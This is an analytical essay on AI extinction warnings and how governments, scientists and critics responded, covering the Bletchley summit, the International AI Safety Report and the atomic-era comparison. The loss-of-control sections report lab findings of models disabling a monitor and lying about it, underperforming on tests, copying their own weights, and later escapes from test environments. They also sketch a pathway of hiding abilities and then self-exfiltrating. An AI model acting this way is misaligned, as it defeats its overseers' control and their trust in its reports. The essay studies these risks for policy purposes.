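On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the extinction statement word for word to the European Parliament. She attributed it to hundreds of "leading AI developers, academics and experts" and spoke of "a narrowing window of opportunity". Her proposals were mild compared with the warning. She called for the EU to adopt its AI Act, then under negotiation, and for an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. She also offered AI start-ups the use of European supercomputers to train their models, which ran counter to the call for a pause.

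Six weeks later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the same sentence in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He published an official analysis of AI risks the same day, with an assessment by the intelligence agencies, and placed loss of control among the "most unlikely but extreme cases". He said that people should not lose sleep over it and that some experts thought it would never happen, but that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the technology's biggest developers gave the warning themselves. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand.

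The summit that Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 brought together about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned problems of control. A draft of 16 October, obtained by Fortune (2023), had traced this harm to the models' "most dangerous capabilities", which the final version changed to "most significant capabilities". The declaration does not use the word "extinction", and its signatories favoured a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

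Ten governments and the EU also joined AI companies in a plan to test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China, which had signed the declaration, among the participants. Participation was voluntary, and Quartz noted that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals. Delegates backed a report on the state of the science, chaired by Bengio.

After the March letter called for a pause, companies kept training larger models, and no government ordered them to stop. Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, had founded his own AI company, xAI, which joined the testing plan in November. The suggestion at Bletchley that came closest to the letter's standard of proof was that governments might presume some models dangerous until their makers had shown otherwise. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley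 Park* (2023) lists this among the "more ambitious policies" that participants left for later meetings, along with giving the companies' voluntary promises legal force.

Whether the letters succeeded in making AI risk a security issue depends on the definition. They got governments to talk about AI as a possible catastrophe, and Sunak created a new institution while citing that danger, which would satisfy Floyd's test. However, the move failed by the Copenhagen School's definition because no government broke or suspended a normal rule. The letters' effect is also hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which had alarmed and impressed politicians before anyone signed the letters.

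### Whether extinction talk serves the companies

Critics have suspected for years that AI companies like to talk about extinction because it helps them. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). Tobacco executives agreed in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. In his account, AI executives instead warned about the end of civilisation. European politicians were negotiating rules in 2023 on documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and those rules threatened profits. He argues that the warnings made these problems look small and suggested that only the people who built the systems could control them.

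Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium observed one. He adds that a 2016 American government document and a 2021 European Commission document did not list societal collapse among AI's risks, but von der Leyen took up the theme in 2023. He doubts that there was a secret meeting and thinks the executives more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

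This account fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter. In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute wrote that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders", and it asked for audits, liability and a halt to the companies' most valuable work. Those demands hardly seem to serve the companies, and few of their staff signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, which required nothing of them. It is therefore more convincing to charge only that company leaders endorsed the warning in the form that committed them to the least.

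Their later conduct can be read in two ways. Floyd compares rhetoric with practice, which would count against executives who warn of extinction and then train a bigger model. The Future of Life Institute suggested a kinder explanation in 2023, that the companies would like a pause themselves but feared losing ground to competitors. If so, they had good reason to want governments to impose one. Altman did ask for government licences for the largest models and an international agency like the one for nuclear energy. But licences can also keep out smaller competitors, so his request fits both readings.

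Kayser-Bril is less convincing on the consequences. He says von der Leyen praised voluntary rules seconds after repeating the warning and pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months later. But in the speech, she called on Parliament to adopt the Act as soon as possible, and then turned to voluntary rules. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and the Commission did not propose postponing some of its main duties until November 2025.

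The Center for AI Safety later helped draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety testing and legal liability on large developers (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). The governor vetoed it in 2024, but the center's help with drafting it shows that some of the campaigners wanted binding law, whatever the companies wanted from talk of extinction.

### Attention to present harms

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar replied to the extinction statement with a related objection that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and the other three belong to Mila, so both the industry and Bengio's institute had people on each side.

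They argue that making extinction risk a "priority" takes time and money from other problems, because governments pass a limited number of laws each year and researchers can study only so much. They would rather spend that time and money on surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and the effect of AI on workers. They argue that societies already make such choices. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, for example, but governments spend little on preventing it because the chance is low. They compare the case for prioritising extinction with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty, multiplied by any probability above zero, outweighs every other consideration.

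They also expect warning signs. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, and it could do without them only after someone had automated mines, factories and shipping. People could intervene at each of those steps. This is a reasonable argument against sudden catastrophe, but it assumes that people will notice the steps and be willing to stop. The pause letter did not lead to a pause, which is a reason to doubt that they would be willing.

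The Future of Life Institute replied that it also took present harms seriously and that the two concerns were "not mutually exclusive", citing its support for the AI Act and for limits on autonomous weapons. This reply addresses the accusation of indifference but not the objection about limited time. A better reply is that work on the two problems overlaps. The University of Oxford (2023) published academics' reactions to Sunak's speech, and one of them made this point from the critics' side, arguing that learning to contain short-term risks could produce strategies for the longer-term ones.

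*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophy paper by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), reconstructs the objection more formally, in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk raises hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, and turns public discussion and legislation towards the future. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from the harm AI does now.

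They find the causal claims weak. The success of ChatGPT explains both the worry and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. More money could also pay for work on both present and future problems. The executives signed the extinction statement alongside academics, politicians and others who had no stake in the companies. Risto Uuk, one of the philosophers, works at the Future of Life Institute, though readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

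Swoboda and colleagues show that the critics have not proved their case, but distraction may still have occurred. Researchers have since tested, in experiments with members of the public, whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another. The Bletchley summit offers a little evidence that it does not, since participants raised elections, bias and inequality even though the organisers had set out to discuss the most advanced models. Kamala Harris, the US vice president, used a speech in London that week to call for action on "the full spectrum" of risks.

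### How solid the underlying claims are

Bareis and colleagues addressed the complaint that warnings of extinction are vague. In September 2024 they searched two databases of academic publications and, after removing duplicates and irrelevant results, read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found many bold claims with little support. Some papers made the danger depend on machines becoming conscious or aware of their own mortality, and few considered who owns the computers or how companies and governments would behave.

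The papers do have these faults, but the review's choice of databases limits what we can conclude from them. The review notes that publications without peer review dominate this debate. Several works cited in the Future of Life Institute's letter, including Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, had appeared only as preprints. The review is therefore good evidence about the journal literature but weaker evidence about the arguments that persuaded the signatories.

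Both sides of the debate use terms loosely. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Bengio has used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably, and that critics also mix up very different harms. A politician who hears these terms can't tell whether an expert means thousands of deaths or human extinction, and the right policy may depend on which one is meant.

### The organisers' later demands

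The Center for AI Safety has not changed its sentence and still presents it as a way to open up discussion. The Future of Life Institute still accepts signatures for the pause letter, but in its later campaigns it asks for more than a six-month pause and relies less on the goodwill of companies. In February 2026, Tegmark said that people's safety must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and called on lawmakers to act. The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration, published the next month, gives more space to the replacement of workers and the concentration of power.

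Its largest campaign is the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has more than 134,000 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban has no end date and would be lifted only with broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The first condition belongs to de Wilde's scientific agenda and the second to the political one. The statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met.

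## The International AI Safety Report and expert surveys of risk

Delegates at Bletchley Park backed a report on the state of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report, the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, had signed both 2023 letters, but in the report he and his co-writers assess evidence without making demands.

In late 2025 a team based partly at MIT asked 272 specialists to estimate the probability that various AI risks would end in catastrophe within five years. The study is not fully independent of the International AI Safety Report, because at least six people helped write both. Many of the study's writers were also among the specialists it surveyed.

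### How Bengio's team makes the report

More than thirty people write the report under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Most of them work at universities, think tanks or research groups. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a panel member.

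The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) limits the panel's role to technical feedback. The writers decide which comments to accept, so they can work faster than the IPCC, but governments can more easily disown the report.

Contributors to the International AI Safety Report do not have to agree with one another. According to a disclaimer at the front, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any single writer or any government. Where experts disagree about a catastrophic risk, the report describes what "some" and "others" believe, usually without giving the number of people on each side.

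The series so far consists of:

- an interim report in May 2024
- the first full edition in January 2025
- a short update in October 2025 on new capabilities
- a second update on 25 November 2025 on safeguards and risk management, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) reproduces
- the second full edition on 3 February 2026, with 220 pages and 1,451 references by the count in BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary

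Nothing newer than the February edition seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The Kenyan press was still covering that edition as current in September, for instance in The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, whereas the first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It describes ways of managing these risks but does not recommend any policy. Although the report discusses human extinction, it is not a securitising move by the Copenhagen School's standard, because it does not ask an audience for extraordinary measures.

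### The assessment of loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that threatens to blackmail a user would not qualify, because its makers can still switch it off. They argue that loss of control would require AI systems to have the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity.

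Most of the evidence on capabilities comes from laboratory experiments. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models did worse than usual on tests when told that a high score would restrict their deployment. In one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that define a trained model) to new servers. But outside these experiments, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and they lost track of long tasks.

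In one experiment on propensity, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a simple game where the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location instead of collecting a coin. Nobody could have seen this from its training scores, because both goals led to the same behaviour during training.

An AI system's opportunity to cause harm depends on how much access companies give it. A customer service chatbot can do little damage, while an agent that can open accounts, run code and create new cloud servers has far more options. Competition gives companies a reason to grant such access early.

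The International AI Safety Report gives no probability for loss of control. It says that some experts find it implausible while others think it could end in human extinction, and that they disagree because they have different expectations about future AI capabilities, behaviour and deployment. The report concludes that there is too little evidence to tell whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would become dangerous.

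The International AI Safety Report gives an equally wide range for AI progress, using four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for structured reasoning and computer work | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
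| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law on computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The International AI Safety Report calls all four scenarios plausible and gives no odds, so a minister who expects AI to stall and one who expects it to overtake human workers can both cite it. The report includes one relevant forecast, from a pilot study that asked whether AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction) gave it 8%.

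### What the cautious wording allows people to claim

On loss of control, the International AI Safety Report says that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". This covers only the systems that researchers had studied before December 2025, so it doesn't prove that scientists have ruled out loss of control, and it shouldn't be applied to models released since. The report's sentence about experts who take extinction seriously shows only that such experts exist. "Some" could mean five people or most of the field, so a campaigner can't present their view as the report's finding.

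Journalists often prefer firmer claims. The German technology news site heise online called existing safety practices "insufficient" in the headline of its article *AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio and colleagues wrote that technical safeguards were improving but had significant limitations. The headline is a fair opinion, but it relies on a standard of safety that they did not set.

Some of the report's wording is also out of date, because the worrying evidence no longer comes almost entirely from staged experiments. By September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed that models had escaped test environments, in some cases reaching live systems, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a digest by the law firm Fladgate. These incidents appear to fall short of the report's definition of loss of control, since the companies could still stop the models.

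### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say the report is meant to help policymakers with what they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and check. Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules that are then hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks because the dilemma is worst where scientists understand least. The UN's scientific panel on AI restated the problem in July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

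The dilemma involves two possible mistakes, and which is worse depends on how much harm each would do and whether anyone could undo it. A useless testing rule costs money until a parliament repeals it, but a loss of control is by definition very hard or impossible to reverse. This is a good argument for taking cheap, reversible measures early, such as requiring companies to report incidents, but a weaker argument for a long ban, which would cost a great deal if the danger turned out to be small.

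Waiting also helps only if the evidence improves, and evidence about loss of control might not. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests, so a reassuring result is now weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use. Even if a government that waits gets many more test results, they could be less trustworthy.

One option is to agree in advance that a developer must take a certain precaution if its model shows a certain capability. Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian government minister, mentions such "if-then" commitments in a foreword. But they require a threshold, and the International AI Safety Report says that for loss of control, it is difficult to choose one and to tell when a model has crossed it.

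### A survey in three rounds

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Anonymity is meant to stop them from simply deferring to the most famous person on the panel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with three rounds between September and November 2025. Its 272 participants came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Of the 272, 214 completed every round.

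The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to new weapons. For each risk in their own field, participants spread 100 points across five levels of harm. Someone who put 15 points on the top level gave catastrophe a 15% chance within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Participants did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as usual and once assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

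| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more. With precautions, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

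The experts also rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk, and gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable but much less responsible. Responsibility is the second part of de Wilde's political agenda, though experts can only say who should accept it.

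Unlike Bengio's team, Saeri and colleagues call for action. They say many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. They want rules, such as liability or compulsory insurance, that make developers bear more of the cost.

### How far to trust the numbers

The definition of catastrophe is broad enough to include a wave of AI-assisted fraud, which could do as much damage as Hurricane Katrina did in 2005 (more than $100 billion) without killing anyone. Citing the 18 risks as evidence about human extinction therefore misuses them.

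Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities of AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they used stricter definitions. One definition covered only events that killed more than 800 million people. The results don't contradict each other, and it's impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from the people who answered.

The way participants were selected probably raised the MIT estimates. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, only 163 (20%) completed the survey, and other participants nominated themselves. People who worry about AI are more likely to take part, and specialists may worry most about the risk they study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research showing that experts in a subject often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

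They describe their averages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. In a calibrated set of forecasts, events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and nobody can check that for catastrophes that have never occurred. MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, uses bolder wording. Its first listed finding is that 18 of 24 areas "carry" at least a 10% probability, which sounds like a measurement.

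Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be linked, so it is also wrong to combine the estimates as if they were independent. A single AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The survey did not ask experts for a combined probability. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9^18). With enough overlap, the combined probability from the survey's estimates could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single estimate.

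Even the count of 18 is rather fragile. False information made the list at 12.8%, but its confidence interval runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, and slightly different wording could have moved it below the cutoff. The order of the five most severe risks means little, because they all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale.

The comparisons within the study are more reliable than the absolute numbers because the same people used the same scale twice. They expected precautions to reduce all 24 risks. They also largely agreed on who was most responsible. Responsibility is partly a value judgement, so experts can't settle it for everyone else, but a government can at least learn that specialists do not expect the public to protect itself.

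### Threat models and causal pathways

A threat model is an attempt to explain how a catastrophe would happen, which a probability does not do. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, defines it as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. He compares it to NASA's planning for a space mission, in which engineers look for failures plausible enough to be worth preventing, without having to prove that any will occur.

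Many threat models are conditional. Bales assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that nobody builds AI agents with unlimited ambitions. Even so, he argues, AI could spread disinformation, make weapons easier to obtain and put people out of work, and these harms could make each other worse until humanity loses its long-term potential. For instance, a country would cope worse with a biological attack if disinformation had destroyed trust in its health officials. Bales deliberately leaves out the ways AI might help, such as by improving cyber defence. He can therefore show that this danger deserves study but not that it is likely.

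Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, says that people mostly describe AI catastrophe in vague terms and calls for them to spell out every step between today's systems and the harm. In Chin's outline for biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a disease, and the consequence is mass death. Filling in the steps between them shows where someone could intervene, for example by testing the model or checking customers' identities. Chin prefers the term "risk modelling" to "threat modelling" because "threat" suggests an attacker, and some AI disasters might not have one.

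One pathway to loss of control might start with a model that hides its abilities during testing. Its developer then gives it wide access to the company's computers, and it copies itself to outside servers that nobody supervises. Breaking the claim into steps makes it easier to check. By the end of 2025, researchers had seen models hide their abilities in experiments, but models still failed at parts of copying themselves to unsupervised servers. Bengio and colleagues list the lack of detailed threat models as a gap in the evidence, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which sets out research priorities, has a section on assessing the risk of losing control.

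Adding detail to a story makes it sound more convincing but less probable. If a pathway has five steps and each is 70% likely once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has a 17% chance. But there may be many pathways, and blocking one leaves the rest open. It is also unreasonable to demand a complete list of pathways when the danger is a system that plans better than its overseers, since it might do something they never thought of. It is fairer to ask for enough detail that someone could show the argument is wrong.

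### Objections to reports by consensus

Reports like Bengio's are easy to criticise for being slow. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it could not consider the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The UN panel did comment on the attack, according to International Business Times UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). Bengio's team tried to solve this problem with short updates in late 2025, but it seems to have published none in the eight months after February 2026. The report's method is less dated than its findings, because anyone studying the newer incidents can still ask whether the agents had the capability, the propensity and the opportunity to escape control.

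Others, such as people who think AI could kill everyone within a decade, may find the report too cautious because its 220 pages contain no recommendations. The best defence is that governments with opposing policies can all use a report that takes no side, and contributors can still campaign under their own names. In DFKI's *2026 international ai safety report published*, Antonio Krüger, who runs the German research centre and sat on the report's advisory panel, called for a national AI safety institute.

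But politicians can also add their own message to a neutral report. In the forewords, the British minister Kanishka Narayan links the report to adopting AI and spreading prosperity, while Vaishnaw links it to fair access to data and computing power. These aims are legitimate, but they don't follow from the evidence on loss of control.

Critics could also challenge the choice of contributors. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit developing AI without goals of its own, and the report mentions this approach among possible remedies. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are also prominent for their worries about AI, are senior advisers. But Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser too, and he and Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's writers, have argued that people should think of AI as a normal technology. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the draft but could not veto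 anything, though the writers depend on such companies for much of what they know about the newest models.

The most serious absence from the panel is the United States, which signed the Bletchley Declaration but is not among the 29 countries with a nominee. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and the US government has the most power over them. American researchers helped write the report, but their government has no particular reason to treat its findings as its own.

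## A threat to humanity or to the nation: the atomic bomb and "Situational Awareness"

In 1945 some of the physicists who had helped build the atomic bomb tried to persuade governments that it endangered all of humanity and that no country should control it alone. The destruction of two cities gave them far better evidence than anyone now has about AI, but they still failed. The United States and the Soviet Union treated the bomb as a matter of national security and built thousands more. Several influential writers now urge the American government to see AI in much the same way, as a contest with China.

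### The atomic scientists' campaign, 1945–1946

In June 1945, a month before the first test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, chaired by the Nobel laureate physicist James Franck, sent the War Department a secret report. They argued that other countries would have the bomb within a few years, so the United States could protect itself only through an international agreement. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead. The report reached only a few officials, most of whom had already made up their minds.

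When the war ended, the scientists could address the public. They set up a federation to lobby Congress, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and published *One World or None*, a book of essays in which the physicist Philip Morrison described what a single bomb would do to Manhattan. They also helped defeat a bill that would have given the army a large part in running atomic energy. Congress instead passed a law in August 1946 that created a civilian commission but imposed secrecy rules so strict that they shut out even Britain, a wartime partner.

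Meanwhile, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson had asked a group of consultants to work out how international control could operate. David Lilienthal chaired the group, and Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of its ideas. The consultants doubted that inspectors could police national atomic industries, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors would then not have to guess at a government's motives, because running its own enrichment plant would itself break the rules.

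President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch told the delegates on 14 June 1946. Lewis-Jones's *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* uses the line as an epigraph. Baruch had added to the plan swift punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, and discuss controls afterwards. At the end of December ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

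Few people making a securitising move have asked for as much as Baruch did. He said that humanity itself was in danger and wanted every government to hand its uranium to an international body. The scientists had mainly tried to persuade Americans, but the plan also needed Stalin's acceptance, which lectures in Chicago or Washington could not win.

### Rivalry and lock-in

The political scientist Nathan Sears made this failure one of three main cases in his dissertation, which he finished shortly before he died in a fire in March 2023. The memorial post *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023* includes the abstract. Sears asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action for the survival of humankind. He argued that the result depends on whether the great powers agree, since no world authority can act for humanity. Their leaders hear two competing accounts of the danger: that the technology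 threatens everyone and states must restrain themselves together, or that a rival threatens the nation and the nation must be stronger. Macrosecuritisation, the attempt to treat a danger as a threat to all humanity, fails when leaders accept the second account and fear "the Other" more than the shared danger.

Sears named three conditions that decide which account prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, how strong the domestic groups on each side are, and what leaders believe about threats. All three were unfavourable in 1946. The war had just left two dominant rival powers, one with a monopoly on the bomb. American generals and many members of Congress expected the monopoly to last and did not want to share the bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb within weeks of Hiroshima.

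Leaders who already distrust each other will naturally describe a new weapon in national terms, so the national framing may be a symptom of their rivalry rather than the reason they fail to agree. Probably no speech by Baruch would have persuaded Stalin to admit inspectors. The evidence that rivalry blocks agreement is therefore much stronger than the evidence that better language could have overcome it.

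*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* puts less weight on rivalry. It argues that anyone who asks states to protect humanity ends up asking them to change the system of sovereign states itself. Policymakers work inside that system, so they tend to "eternalize" the danger, coming to see it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. The evidence comes from the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. If this is right, even friendly governments might resist having foreign inspectors in their data centres.

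Another explanation concerns timing. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, examines how a technology that could destroy civilisation gets adopted and then becomes permanent. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a forum post by the same author, summarises the answer. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's existence or required extraordinary measures. Many scientists and politicians wanted international control, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies, alliances and budgets had formed around the weapon, and getting rid of it had become difficult. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. It resembles the evidence dilemma in Bengio's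 report, except that people already knew from Hiroshima that the bomb worked and were still arguing about what its existence meant.

The author also explains why the arrangement persists. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, though far worse if one comes. If deterrence had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 4% chance of failing during a president's four-year term and about a 63% chance over a century. Each generation of leaders can reasonably take the small risk and leave the rest to its successors. Similarly, in Cold War surveys, many Americans thought a nuclear war could well kill them, but few named it among the country's biggest problems, apparently because it seemed distant and they could do nothing about it.

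The author extends the argument to AI only tentatively. Many people think superintelligence would bring a single period of danger, after which humanity would be safe if the systems shared its goals. The author doubts this, because keeping AI under control might be an ongoing task that somebody could later fail at. In that case, each further step could look profitable and fairly safe while the total risk kept growing. The comparison is limited because nobody has shown that AI carries an annual risk of catastrophe that could be added up in this way.

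### How American institutions write about AI

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) looked for both kinds of language in American debates about AI. They chose 25 texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations or experts, and two news outlets, CNN and the New York Times. They used software to mark passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". Some codes came from securitisation theory, and others were added after a first reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and noted which codes occurred together.

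"Security" was the most common code listed, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times but never with "militarisation", while "adversary" appeared with "militarisation" 18 times and with "regulation" once. Passages about catastrophe were therefore largely separate from passages about enemies, and the two often came from different organisations.

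The contrast is clearest in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress.

| Share of all codes in the document | Executive order, 2023 | Commission's report, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Militarisation | 1.60% | 10.67% |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read the order as risk-based securitisation, because it presents AI as an unusual danger but calls for precaution and oversight. They read the commission's report, in which they counted 696 references to China, as threat-based. They attribute the difference mainly to the institutions' purposes, since a defence body looks for opponents and an administrative department looks for things to regulate. They also consider a political explanation, because most of the threat-based texts date from Donald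 Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they call the evidence inconclusive. One of Trump's orders, from 2020, reads much like the risk-based texts. Two texts did not securitise AI, including a 2024 State Department statement that identified no enemy and nothing in need of protection.

Scientific and technical bodies mostly described the danger as one to humanity. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between prominent scientists, issued statements at Oxford, Beijing and Venice that called for international governance of a catastrophic risk. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class these statements as risk-based and the 2023 sentence on extinction as threat-based. The second label is debatable because the sentence names no extraordinary measure. Even some articles that dismissed extinction as fiction treated AI as a problem for the whole world.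 The exceptions were Project 2025, a conservative policy programme that demanded an end to American help for Chinese AI, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness".

The study is useful for describing the language these documents use, but its percentages are weak evidence. Twenty-five texts from one country are a small sample, and the researchers selected government documents that already linked AI to security, technological risk or emerging threats. The main comparison is between two documents written four years apart, one before ChatGPT and one after. Counting codes also fails to separate a document's subject from its attitude. The highest militarisation score, 43.7%, belongs to a report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs both parties and makes no recommendations. The report's assigned topic was AI and national security, so it was almost bound to discuss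 the armed forces.

A policy can also look like ordinary regulation while relying on national defence powers. Biden's order required companies to report on the training and testing of their largest models. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare this to routine practice in the drug and aviation industries and say that such a rule needs no securitisation. But the order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

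### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 and founded an investment firm focused on AI. He extended recent trends in computing power and software efficiency and found it plausible that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. Companies could then run millions of copies, which might make a decade of progress in a year and produce systems far more capable than people. He argued that whoever had such systems first could gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that American laboratories guarded their models so badly that Chinese spies could steal them. He concluded that the government would have to step in, and expected something like a new Manhattan Project by 2027 or 2028.

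In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner describes a "free world", led by the United States, that is threatened chiefly by China. He mentions national security about five times as often as humanity. He says that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead, and he largely dismisses a pause without examining how one might work. By Sears's account, such language defeats cooperation.

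Aschenbrenner does take loss of control seriously, but he argues that racing could reduce the risk. A country only two months ahead could lose its lead if it paused, whereas with a lead of one or two years, the United States could spend six months making sure its systems were safe. This would be a sensible plan if China would race whatever America did, and those who prefer a treaty need to explain why China would keep to it.

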